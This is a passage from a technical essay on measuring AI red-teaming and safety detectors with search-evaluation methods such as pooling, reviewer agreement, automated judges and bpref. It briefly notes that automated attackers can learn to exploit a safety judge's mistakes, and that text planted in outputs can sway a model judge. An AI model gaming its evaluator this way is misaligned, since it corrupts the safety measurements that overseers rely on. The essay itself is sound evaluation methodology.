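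Red-team methods that look different can still search in the same places. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, reports that teams often repurpose existing attack datasets instead of writing new ones. Those datasets reflect their makers' ideas of what counts as harm, and most are in English. Two teams that start from the same dataset therefore contribute to the pool more like one team than two.

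A similar concern applies to in-house teams. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) repeats the criticism that their members are too alike and rely on the developer's harm categories instead of those that users might name. Members of a stereotyped group may also notice harms that others miss. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites earlier work in which group members rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

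Automated attackers can become less varied as they improve. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model three times with a reward only for success. After training, its attacks on a given request were on average about 62% as different from one another as the untrained model's, while its success rate had risen sharply. The experiment used one attacker and only 26 test requests, but any training that rewards only success provides no incentive for variety. A pool filled by several such attackers could contain hundreds of successful attacks but only a few kinds of failure.

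The instructions given to red-teamers matter too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in 13 ways, including length and how precisely they named a harm. For an experiment, the researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and to autonomy) at three levels of detail, from the broad kind of harm to one specific example.

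This gave 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried each one on five open-weight target models, for 22,500 attempts. An automated judge scored the 20,812 usable responses.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
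| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |

The averages hide differences between kinds of harm. More detail steadily lowered the success rate for physical harm, from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the medium level and then rose to 22.7%.

Changing the kind of harm named in the team's instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as changing the target model. The first typically shifted the odds by a factor of 1.24, and the second by 1.31. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

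The results for kind of harm and level of detail are firmer than those for examples and definitions. Feffer and colleagues set the first two themselves, but whether instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five exercises they came from, so other differences between the exercises could explain those results. The attacker was also a language model, and the people the instructions were written for might respond differently. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker and a stronger target.

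Feffer and colleagues conclude that the design of an exercise largely determines which risks it covers. This goes somewhat beyond their data, which measure how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of failure they exposed. For pooling, though, the conclusion is hard to avoid. If every team has instructions to look for physical harm, the pool will contain little else, and the leave-out-uniques test will not show that anything is missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

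### A procedure for safety testers

No procedure can guarantee an unbiased pool, but testers can make bias less likely and improve their chances of noticing it.

1. **Recruit contributors that search in different ways.** For detectors, this could mean a keyword filter, a trained classifier, a language model that reads the written safety criteria, and a person searching by hand. For red-team methods, it could mean subject specialists, members of the public and an automated attacker. Methods that share a base model or a set of starting prompts should count as one team.

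2. **Vary the instructions and publish them.** At least one team should have broad instructions that name no particular harm. If testers cannot release the exact wording, they can describe its length, its examples and the harms it names.

3. **Pool every team to the same depth.** If there are labels to spare, testers can use them to follow promising leads, but they should record which labels came from that search and check whether the ranking changes without them.

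4. **Judge a random sample of what nobody flagged.** TREC did something similar in 2006, when its terabyte track judged both a pool and a deep random sample, as Soboroff (2007) describes in *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments*. For detectors, the sample comes from the transcripts outside the pool. For red-team methods, it comes from the attempts that each method ranked too low to submit. Testers should record each item's chance of selection, because they will need it to weight the results.

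5. **Run the leave-out-uniques test by team before publishing.** The changes in score should be small compared with the gaps between the methods. If two detectors differ by 3% and leaving out a team moves scores by 8%, the labels cannot tell a newcomer which of the two it beats.

6. **Judge what each newcomer adds.** Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, left out each of six families of search system in turn and counted its unique documents as non-relevant. This reversed 8 and 10 pairs of systems on two datasets, one pair on a third and none on a fourth. Judging the missing documents removed all 19 errors.

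The random sample is likely to reveal unsafe transcripts that the detectors missed only if there are many of them. Suppose six teams' detectors rank 10,000 transcripts, and their top 50s together contain 180 distinct transcripts. Testers judge those and a random 300 of the other 9,820. If 98 of the 9,820 are unsafe, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 5%, but if only ten are unsafe, it is about 73%.

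The leave-out-uniques test also needs some overlap between teams. If every rewording of an attack counts as a separate finding, almost every finding is unique, and leaving out a team removes nearly all of its score however good the pool is. Testers should merge rewordings of the same attack before running the test. If the merged findings still barely overlap, the old labels are of little use for scoring a new method, and people will have to judge its findings from scratch.

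## Judging the pool: human disagreement and automated judges

People must decide which outputs in the pool are unsafe, and they will disagree about some of them. In search evaluation, such disagreement changes the systems' scores but seldom their ranking. It matters more in safety testing, because a pool may contain only a handful of unsafe outputs.

### How disagreement affects search rankings

For one of the early TREC collections, NIST had three people independently judge documents for each of 48 topics. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, scored the same runs with different combinations of these judgments and found that the runs' rankings barely changed. NIST reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings.

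The judges agreed much less. A common measure is overlap, the number of documents that both judges call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. Overlap with the original judge was 0.42 for one additional judge and 0.49 for the other. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) shows that these figures are too high. The additional judges saw about 91% of the documents that the original judge had called relevant, but only 14% of the rest, so the comparison missed most of the documents that only the additional judges would have called relevant. Over the whole pool, the estimated overlap was 0.30 and 0.35.

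In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 43 topics from a 2019 TREC test that used short passages and four grades of relevance. Two new judges rejudged passages for each topic. Agreement on the four grades was lower still, yet tau between the old and new system rankings averaged about 0.88 to 0.90. Systems based on large language models changed position the most, and some that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a word-matching search fell significantly.

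Search rankings stay stable partly because researchers average over dozens of topics, so one judge's quirks on one topic have little effect, and partly because judges disagree mostly about borderline documents. The absolute scores are less stable, but Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, calls them "not meaningful" anyway. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't disregard the absolute number of unsafe outputs.

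### Why a few labels can decide a safety comparison

An average TREC-8 topic has about 95 relevant documents, so rejecting two would remove about 2% of them. A harm category might have only six unsafe outputs in its pool, and rejecting two would remove a third. Suppose two reviewers read the same 300 outputs from red-team methods X and Y. Reviewer 2 rejects two of X's outputs that Reviewer 1 called unsafe, and labels as unsafe one of Y's outputs that Reviewer 1 did not.

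| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs from X | 4 | 2 |
| Unsafe outputs from Y | 2 | 3 |

The reviewers agree on 297 of the 300 labels, or 99%, but disagree about which method found more unsafe outputs.

Agreement of 99% sounds impressive, but two people who labelled outputs unsafe at random, at the same rates as these reviewers, would agree 96.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

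κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.99 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964) = 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

An early study of red teaming found less agreement than that. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks on two Anthropic models by how far the attack had made the model "say something bad". They measured agreement with a version of kappa for more than two raters. On a five-point scale, kappa among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings. They had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, which they considered complex and subjective.

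People still disagree when they are given written criteria. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, gave pairs of students five criteria, covering discrimination, offensive content, encouragement of violence or illegal acts, leaks of personal information, and bullying or hate speech. The students ranked the answers of three small models to 984 prompts, and two experts ranked the answers to 85 of them. The similarity between the experts' and the students' rankings, measured by rank-biased overlap, was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not comparable with kappa.

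Harmful outputs were common in both studies. The students called about half or more of each model's answers harmful, and the attackers in the 2022 study reported success about 35% of the time. So neither study shows how well people agree when harmful outputs are rare, such as one in a thousand.

### Criteria, reviewers and reading order

Vague criteria are one source of disagreement. Parry and colleagues asked their judges to write down how they understood each query. For "is cdg airport in main paris", two judges understood the query as being about the airport's distance from the city. One also gave some credit to passages that only placed it near Paris, while the other rejected most of the pool, and kappa was 0.08. A harm category called "help with fraud" leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

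Longer instructions may not help, though. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites one study in which more detailed instructions did not reduce errors, and another that attributed most errors to judges not following their instructions. Criteria that settle the borderline cases reviewers encounter seem more useful. Testers can find these cases by having every reviewer label a small trial set, and then add a ruling and an example wherever the labels differ.

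Bpref needs a binary label, so testers may as well ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output gives steps that a reader could follow. Reviewers should also copy out the passage that breaks the criterion. Sakai, Tao and colleagues, in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, cite an experiment in which crowd workers judged more accurately when they had to supply such an excerpt.

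Some outputs need a specialist to judge them. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers could evaluate instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. They also let reviewers preview and skip disturbing transcripts. This is humane, but it could leave the worst outputs unlabelled unless testers pass them to someone else.

With three reviewers per output, testers can take a majority vote. Suppose each reviewer wrongly calls 1% of safe outputs unsafe and misses 10% of unsafe ones. If their errors were independent, the majority would wrongly flag 0.03% of safe outputs and miss 2.8% of unsafe ones. The real gain is smaller because reviewers tend to misjudge the same borderline outputs.

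Three readings of a 300-item pool make 900 labels per harm category. To reduce that number, a second reviewer could read only part of the pool, but that part should include a random sample of the outputs that the first reviewer called safe as well as those called unsafe. Without the sample, the second reviewer would correct false alarms but never see the unsafe outputs that the first one missed, which repeats the flaw in the early TREC comparison.

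When reviewers disagree, the person who wrote the criteria is a natural referee but can be wrong. In 2022, Sakai and colleagues built a web search collection, writing the topics and judging the documents themselves. Two outsiders also judged each document. Sakai and colleagues later rechecked documents that only the outsiders had accepted, and decided that almost half were relevant. An outvoted reviewer should therefore be able to give reasons before the referee decides.

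The order in which people read the pool can influence their labels. Organisers of some search tests show judges the most widely retrieved documents first. Sakai and colleagues found that judges tend to label these documents relevant, but later work by Sakai and some of the same colleagues concluded that the judges' motivation and training may matter more than the order. For red-team results, random order still seems safer, because a reviewer who knows that several methods submitted similar findings may expect them to be unsafe. As at TREC, reviewers should not know where each item came from.

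Finally, testers should keep every reviewer's labels, not just the final verdict, and repeat the comparison with different combinations of labels, as Voorhees did. Three reviewers and five harm categories give 3^5 = 243 ways to choose one reviewer's labels for each category, few enough to try them all. If X beats Y in 240 of them, the result hardly depends on who judged, but it does if X wins in only 140.

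### Automated labels for items nobody read

Language models can label far more outputs than people can, so they could be used to fill the gaps in the human judgments. In search tests, their labels can produce a ranking close to the one from full human judgments, even when many of the labels are wrong. *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (MacAvaney and Soldaini, 2023) kept a single known relevant passage for each query. On a 2019 TREC test, counting all the other passages as non-relevant gave a ranking whose tau with the full-judgment ranking was about −0.20. Labels from a language model raised tau to 0.90, although the model could not reliably identify all the relevant passages.

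Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, kept 10% of the judgments and used language models to label the rest, which gave an average tau of 0.87 with one model and 0.92 with another. But they removed relevant documents at random, whereas a real pool is most likely to lack the documents that only a new kind of system finds. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) examined that case in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*. They found that labels from GPT-3.5 moved a new system further from its correct rank than labels from a Llama 3.1 model given a few human judgments.

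In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026), people judge the top three documents from each run, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labels those at ranks 4 to 10. The researchers used a correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement, to measure how closely the combined labels matched the full human judgments on which pairs of systems differ significantly.

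| Labels | 2019 passages | 2020 passages | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for the top three only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Plus model labels, no guidance | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Plus model labels, guided by relevant examples (best result) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Plus model labels, guided by a description drawn from the human labels (best result) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Without guidance, the extra labels were worse than none on all three collections. Guidance made them helpful on the two collections of short passages, but they still did harm on TREC-8, whose documents are much longer. A stronger model might do better, but transcripts of AI agents can be longer than news articles, so testers should check the benefit on their own material.

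Researchers disagree about whether automated labels can fully replace human ones. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared automated labels with NIST's human judgments on a 2024 TREC test. Tau between the two resulting system rankings was 0.89, and the researchers concluded that automated judgments could replace fully manual ones for comparing runs. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, replied that poor systems, which any judge can recognise, inflate this figure. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51.

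Some of that drop would probably also occur between two human judges, because the best systems have similar scores and people had judged only 27 queries. Those reasons account less well for Clarke and Dietz's other evidence. One team merged the results of 15 searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and submitted them in an order based on its grades. This run came fifth according to the automated judge and 28th according to people. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system using the official automated judge to reorder its results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by that judge's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human ones.

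In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024) found that some runs moved more than 40 places when GPT-4 judged relevance. Even with equal numbers of topics, 36% to 72% of the system pairs that did not differ significantly under human labels did differ significantly under GPT-4's. However, GPT-4 and the human judges had labelled different topics, which must account for some of the discrepancy. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that automated labels on Portuguese collections gave similar rankings on some measures but not on others, such as the share of relevant results in the top ten.

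Automated labels are therefore good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but much less reliable for choosing between the best few. The danger of circular results is at least as great in red teaming. An automated attacker often learns from a judge's scores, and if testers use the same judge to label the results, they reward the attacker for exploiting the judge's mistakes. A detector built on the model that does the labelling has the same problem. Clarke and Dietz also cite evidence that text planted in a document can cause a model to label it relevant, and attackers could plant such text in what a safety judge reads.

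Testers should compute bpref first from human labels alone, then again with the automated labels added. The second score is a different measurement because it includes items that only a model has labeled safe or unsafe, which bpref would otherwise have ignored.

### Why most flagged outputs can be safe

Published error rates for safety judges are scarce, and they show errors in both directions. The MLCommons judges described earlier tended to be too strict, but in the experiment by Atil and colleagues, three large models from 2024 labeled fewer answers harmful than people did. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the students about as well as the experts did (0.67 against 0.66), but it agreed less well with the experts (0.57).

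The effect of a given error rate on a result depends on how rare unsafe outputs are. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe outputs that it does not flag. Suppose a target model produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
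| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged outputs are unsafe, about one in twelve. The apparent unsafe rate is 1.089%, 11 times the true rate of 0.1%. The judge in the *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 23.6% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of other responses. A judge with those error rates would flag about 2,374 outputs here, of which 76 would be unsafe, and the apparent rate would be 24 times the true rate.

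If 60 of the 300 outputs in a good pool were unsafe, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would still do well, correctly flagging 54 of them and wrongly flagging two or three safe ones. Most of its flags may be wrong outside the pool, where most unjudged items lie and unsafe outputs are much rarer. Testers who check their judge on the pool may miss this and conclude that its flags are nearly always right.

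### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If testers know the judge's sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*), they can work back from the apparent rate *p* to the true unsafe rate π. In these symbols, the earlier equation for the expected attack success rate becomes

*p* = *Se* × π + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

*p* = π × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*)

and therefore

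π = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example,

π = (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001,

which is the true rate of 0.1%.

The weak point is the numerator, a small difference between two much larger numbers. The judge wrongly flags about 1% of the outputs, and the testers are trying to measure something a tenth of that size. If the true specificity is 99.0% but the testers assume another value, this happens:

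| Assumed specificity | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | −0.46% |
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point can double the estimate or push it below zero. Sensitivity matters far less. If the testers assumed it was 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would be 0.11%.

Measuring specificity accurately enough takes many human labels. With 1,000 safe outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 38,000 safe outputs. If people instead labelled 38,000 random outputs and counted the unsafe ones, they would expect to find 38 and could estimate the rate to within about 0.03 points. At this prevalence, correcting the automated judge's rate would therefore give a less precise estimate than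 using the same number of labels to count unsafe outputs directly.

A judge's errors can also differ between target models, as in the earlier comparison of attack success rates. When unsafe outputs are this rare, even a tiny difference in specificity can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A's true unsafe rate is 0.10% and model B's is 0.05%, and the judge's specificity is 99.0% on A and 98.9% on B. The apparent rates are 1.09% for A and 1.14% for B, so the safer model looks worse. Testers would have to measure specificity separately for each model, on the kinds of output the test produces.

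They would also need very reliable reviewers. If reviewers wrongly label even 0.1% of safe outputs as unsafe, their labels cannot be used to measure the judge's specificity to within 0.1 percentage points.

When unsafe outputs are this rare, an automated judge is more useful for deciding what people should read. In the example, reviewers who read all 1,089 flagged outputs would see 90 of the 100 unsafe ones. To estimate how many the judge missed, they would also have to read a random sample of the outputs it did not flag and combine the two sets of labels.

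## Computing bpref, and the evidence that it is robust

Bpref, short for "binary preference", compares the judged unsafe outputs in a run with the judged safe ones, and the score falls when a safe output ranks above an unsafe one.

A few hundred labels give thousands of such comparisons. If reviewers find 60 unsafe outputs in a pool of 300, there are 60 × 240 = 14,400 pairs of one unsafe and one safe output. Buckley and Voorhees tried 12 variants of bpref and found that raw counts of wrongly ordered pairs average badly across topics, because they depend on how many items people judged for each topic. The formula therefore limits how many non-relevant items can count against a run.

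### The formula

For one topic, let *R* be the number of items judged relevant (here, unsafe) and *N* the number judged non-relevant (safe). For each relevant item in a run, let *n* be the number of judged non-relevant items ranked above it. Then

bpref = (1/*R*) × Σ [1 − min(*R*, *n*) / min(*R*, *N*)]

where the sum runs over the judged relevant items that the run retrieved. A relevant item that the run missed adds 0 to the sum but still counts in *R*. Testers then average the scores over topics.

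Judged safe outputs usually outnumber judged unsafe ones, so min(*R*, *N*) is *R*. An unsafe output with no judged safe output above it scores 1. Each judged safe output above it lowers its score by 1/*R*, and the score is 0 once there are *R* or more.

The denominator matters when there are fewer safe outputs than unsafe ones. If reviewers found six unsafe outputs and four safe ones, an unsafe output ranked below all four safe outputs scores 1 − 4/4 = 0. Dividing by *R* instead would give it 1 − 4/6 = 0.33, even though it is in the worst possible position.

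### A worked example

Suppose a detector ranks eleven outputs as follows, with U for judged unsafe, S for judged safe and ? for unjudged:

S ? ? U S U ? S U S S

Here *R* = 3 and *N* = 5. The table shows what each unsafe output contributes to bpref and to average precision.

| Rank of unsafe output | Judged safe outputs above it | Bpref | Average precision, unjudged counted as safe | Average precision, unjudged removed |
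|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 − 1/3 = 0.667 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 − 2/3 = 0.333 | 2/6 = 0.333 | 2/4 = 0.500 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 − 3/3 = 0 | 3/9 = 0.333 | 3/6 = 0.500 |
| Mean | | 0.333 | 0.306 | 0.500 |

Bpref is 0.333 with or without the unjudged outputs in the list, and it would still be 0.333 if the detector had ranked a thousand of them at the top. Average precision depends on how testers treat the unjudged outputs, and counting them as safe lowers it from 0.5 to 0.306.

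That penalty can fall hardest on good systems. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines systems in which a language model answers questions from passages found by a search engine. With the weakest search method, 71.6% of the results contained no passage labelled relevant, but according to a second language model only 45.0% lacked the answer. With the strongest method, the figures were 18.4% and 4.9%. The labels therefore overstated failures by a factor of 1.6 for the weakest method and 3.8 for the strongest. This factor rose with better search only when the researchers counted passages with part of the answer as sufficient.

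The score can still be inaccurate even though bpref leaves out the unjudged outputs. If reviewers later judged all three in the example, bpref would rise to 0.67 if they were all unsafe and fall to 0 if they were all safe. As with pooling in general, the aim is to order the runs reliably rather than to score them accurately.

### Bpref-10 for topics with few relevant items

Bpref is very coarse when there are only one or two relevant items. In the earlier comparison of target models, model B had one unsafe output, so ranking a single safe output above it reduced the score to 1 − 1/1 = 0.

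Buckley and Voorhees used a gentler version, bpref-10, in their experiments:

bpref-10 = (1/*R*) × Σ [1 − *n* / (10 + *R*)]

Here *n* counts only the first 10 + *R* judged non-relevant items in the run. The same mistake now gives a score of 1 − 1/11 = 0.91 instead of 0. Bpref-10 distinguishes more rankings, but it also gives a high score to a detector that made a mistake at the top of its ranking. Bpref and bpref-10 scores are not comparable, so testers should say which one they used.

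### The 2005 correction to trec_eval

Most search researchers compute bpref with trec_eval, a program by Chris Buckley. In November 2005, Ian Soboroff of NIST asked about part of the code, and Buckley (2005) announced that it contained a bug. The denominator counted only the judged non-relevant documents that the run had retrieved, instead of all those judged for the topic.

In Buckley's example, a run retrieves five judged documents, the first non-relevant and the next four relevant. It misses three other non-relevant documents and two relevant ones, so *R* = 6 and *N* = 4. The old code divided by the number of non-relevant documents retrieved, which was 1. Each retrieved relevant document therefore scored 1 − 1/1 = 0, and so did the run. The corrected code divides by 4, so each of the four retrieved relevant documents scores 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The two missed ones score 0, and bpref is (4 ×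 3/4) / 6 = 0.5.

For ordinary TREC runs, which list up to 1,000 documents per topic, the bug hardly mattered. Tau between the system rankings before and after the fix was 0.95 to 0.98. Scores changed noticeably only on topics with hundreds of relevant documents. On one topic with 372, the average score rose from 0.19 to 0.32. In a 2005 test of search speed, where runs listed only 20 documents per topic, the corrected scores were about 50% higher and tau was about 0.90.

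Red-team runs are also likely to be short, and testers who write their own code could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a pool has 60 unsafe and 240 safe findings, and two methods submit 30 each. Method X lists two safe findings and then 28 unsafe ones, while Method Y lists ten unsafe findings and then 20 safe ones.

| | Old formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0 | 0.45 |
| Method Y | 0.17 | 0.17 |

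The old formula ranks Y first, although X found almost three times as many unsafe outputs. Since version 8.0, trec_eval has used the corrected formula, but it keeps the old formulas under names that begin with "old_bpref" so researchers can compare results with earlier work.

### The 2004 experiment

Craswell (2018) writes in *Bpref* that the measure is meant to give the same outcome from incomplete judgments that MAP would give from complete ones. Buckley and Voorhees tested this by discarding judgments from well-judged collections, using the documents, topics and runs from three years of TREC.

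| Collection | Documents | Topics | Relevant documents per topic | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 528,000 | 50 | 95 | 124 |
| TREC-10 | 1.7 million | 50 | 67 | 77 |
| TREC-12 | 528,000 | 100 | 61 | 73 |

The experiment excluded runs that had retrieved less than 95% of the maximum number of documents, because bpref depends on how many documents a run retrieves. This removed 31 runs, 20 of them from TREC-10. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about short runs or runs of very different lengths.

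With the full set of judgments, bpref-10 and MAP ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Tau between them was 0.93 for TREC-8, 0.90 for TREC-10 and 0.94 for TREC-12. Precision at 10, or P(10), is the share of a run's first ten documents that are relevant. It agreed less well with MAP, with a tau between 0.72 and 0.81.

Buckley and Voorhees then shuffled each topic's relevant and judged non-relevant documents separately. They kept the first 90% of each list, then 80%, and so on down to 1%, which gave 16 smaller sets of judgments. Every topic kept at least one relevant and ten non-relevant documents. For each measure, they compared the ranking from each smaller set with the ranking from the full set.

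Bpref-10 was the most robust overall. On TREC-10, the noisiest collection, tau stayed above 0.9 until only half the judgments remained. On TREC-8, it stayed above 0.9 down to 25% of the judgments, when the average topic had about 434 judged documents, 24 of them relevant. At a tau of 0.9, one pair of runs in twenty swaps order, which is about 380 of the 7,626 pairs on TREC-8.

The MAP rankings changed more quickly than the bpref-10 rankings as judgments were removed. MAP scores also fell steadily, while bpref-10 scores rose slightly until the judgment sets became very small. Stable scores are useful because reviewers never find the same share of relevant items for every topic. If scores fall as judgments go missing, the poorly judged topics have less influence on the average.

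By contrast, P(10)'s agreement with its original ranking dropped at the first cuts to the judgments and then levelled off. On TREC-10, P(10) did slightly better than bpref-10 once 40% or fewer of the judgments remained. Buckley and Voorhees explain that P(10) uses so little information that it soon has little left to lose.

Missing labels can change which of two detectors has the higher average precision. Suppose a set contains ten unsafe outputs and hundreds of safe ones. Detector A puts the unsafe outputs at ranks 1, 3, 5 and so on to 19. Detector B ranks two safe outputs first and then all ten unsafe ones. Reviewers judge either every output or a random fifth of the unsafe outputs and a random fifth of the safe ones. In the second case, they judge only two unsafe outputs, and the scores are averages over all the samples they might draw.

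| Score | A, all judged | B, all judged | A, a fifth judged | B, a fifth judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, unjudged counted as safe | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Bpref | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average precision, unjudged removed | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

With all the labels, both measures score B higher than A. With a fifth of the labels, average precision scores A higher if the unjudged outputs count as safe. The unsafe output that A ranked first still contributes 1.0 whenever it is in the sample. The one A ranked 19th contributed 10/19 = 0.53 when reviewers had judged everything, but now contributes 2/19 = 0.11, because eight of the ten unsafe outputs are unjudged and count as safe. The output at rank 1 therefore makes up most of A's score. Bpref still scores B well above A, and so does average precision when testers remove the unjudged outputs.

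### How far the 2004 results carry over

The percentages in the 2004 experiment can mislead safety testers, because the number of relevant items matters as well as the share that people have judged. Buckley and Voorhees warned that small numbers probably dominated the results for their smallest sets. Depending on the collection, 8% to 18% of topics had only one relevant document left with 10% of the judgments kept, rising to between 26% and 40% of topics with 5% kept.

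With 25% of the judgments, the average TREC-8 topic had 24 relevant items and bpref-10 was still reliable. A harm category with six unsafe outputs in its pool has far fewer relevant items, about as many as the average topic had with 6% of the judgments. Testers who find six unsafe outputs in every 300 would have to label about 1,200 outputs per category to reach 24.

Comparisons between runs are also less reliable with fewer topics, because the error of an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of topics. Buckley and Voorhees estimated how far apart two runs' average scores had to be for 95% confidence that one run was really better. With all the judgments, the necessary gap in bpref-10 was 9.3% of the best run's score on TREC-8 and 15.8% on TREC-10. If a safety test had five harm categories instead of 50 topics, and they varied as much as the topics in TREC-8, the necessary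 gap would be about 29%. Testers could have many more topics if they treated each test prompt as one, but each topic would then have fewer unsafe outputs.

The random cuts also treated every run the same way, unlike a biased pool. Buckley and Voorhees said that more work was needed to conclude that bpref was fair to novel systems outside the pool. They noted that one sufficient condition for its validity is that a document a system retrieves at a given rank is equally likely to have been judged whether or not it is relevant.

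Buckley and Voorhees also tested what happens when judged documents disappear from a collection, as web pages do. A safety team would face this problem if it had to delete old transcripts for privacy reasons. They kept all the judgments but removed random documents from the runs, up to half of the collection. None of the measures degraded much. Tau generally fell below 0.9 only when half the documents were removed, and on TREC-8 it stayed above 0.9 even then for MAP and bpref-10. For this problem, bpref has no clear advantage over average precision.

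### Condensed lists as an alternative

Once the unjudged items are removed, bpref may not be needed at all. Sakai and Kando (2007), in *A Further Note on Alternatives to Bpref*, call a run without its unjudged documents a condensed list. They argue that applying ordinary measures to condensed lists is simpler and better than using bpref. Yilmaz and Aslam had already proposed the version that uses average precision in 2006, under the name "induced average precision". They proposed it alongside inferred average precision, which estimates the true score from a sample.

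The two measures are closely related. If a relevant item is at rank *r*′ in the condensed list and has *n* judged non-relevant items above it, the precision at that point is (*r*′ − *n*)/*r*′. So

condensed average precision = (1/*R*) × Σ (1 − *n*/*r*′)

while bpref, in the usual case where *R* is no larger than *N*, is

bpref = (1/*R*) × Σ (1 − min(*R*, *n*)/*R*).

How much a non-relevant item lowers average precision depends on how near the top it is. Sakai's *Metrics, Statistics, Tests* gives the example of a relevant document that moves from rank 2 to rank 1, which raises its contribution from 0.5 to 1. If the only relevant document in a list moves from rank 100 to rank 99, its contribution rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. In bpref, each judged non-relevant item above a relevant one lowers the relevant item's score by 1/*R*, until that score reaches 0. When *R* is large, a mistake at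 the very top therefore lowers bpref very little.

Sakai and Kando compared the measures using runs from TREC's 2003 and 2004 robust tracks. Buckley and Voorhees's TREC-12 data also came from the 2003 track. Sakai and Kando added Japanese and Chinese search tests from NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart to TREC, and cut the judgments at random in the same way, down to 10%.

They then took one run from each team and counted the pairs of runs whose scores differed by a statistically significant amount under each measure. They call this count the measure's discriminative power. With all the judgments, 77 of the 120 pairs in the TREC 2003 data differed significantly under condensed average precision and 69 under bpref. The table shows the counts with only 10% of the judgments.

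| Data | Pairs of runs | Condensed average precision | Bpref | Ordinary average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2003 | 120 | 63 (53%) | 47 (39%) | 13 (11%) |
| TREC 2004 | 91 | 46 (51%) | 37 (41%) | 15 (16%) |
| NTCIR Japanese | 66 | 44 (67%) | 39 (59%) | 34 (52%) |
| NTCIR Chinese | 55 | 39 (71%) | 39 (71%) | 28 (51%) |

Bpref did much better than ordinary average precision, as Buckley and Voorhees would have expected. But condensed average precision beat bpref on three of the four sets and matched it on the fourth.

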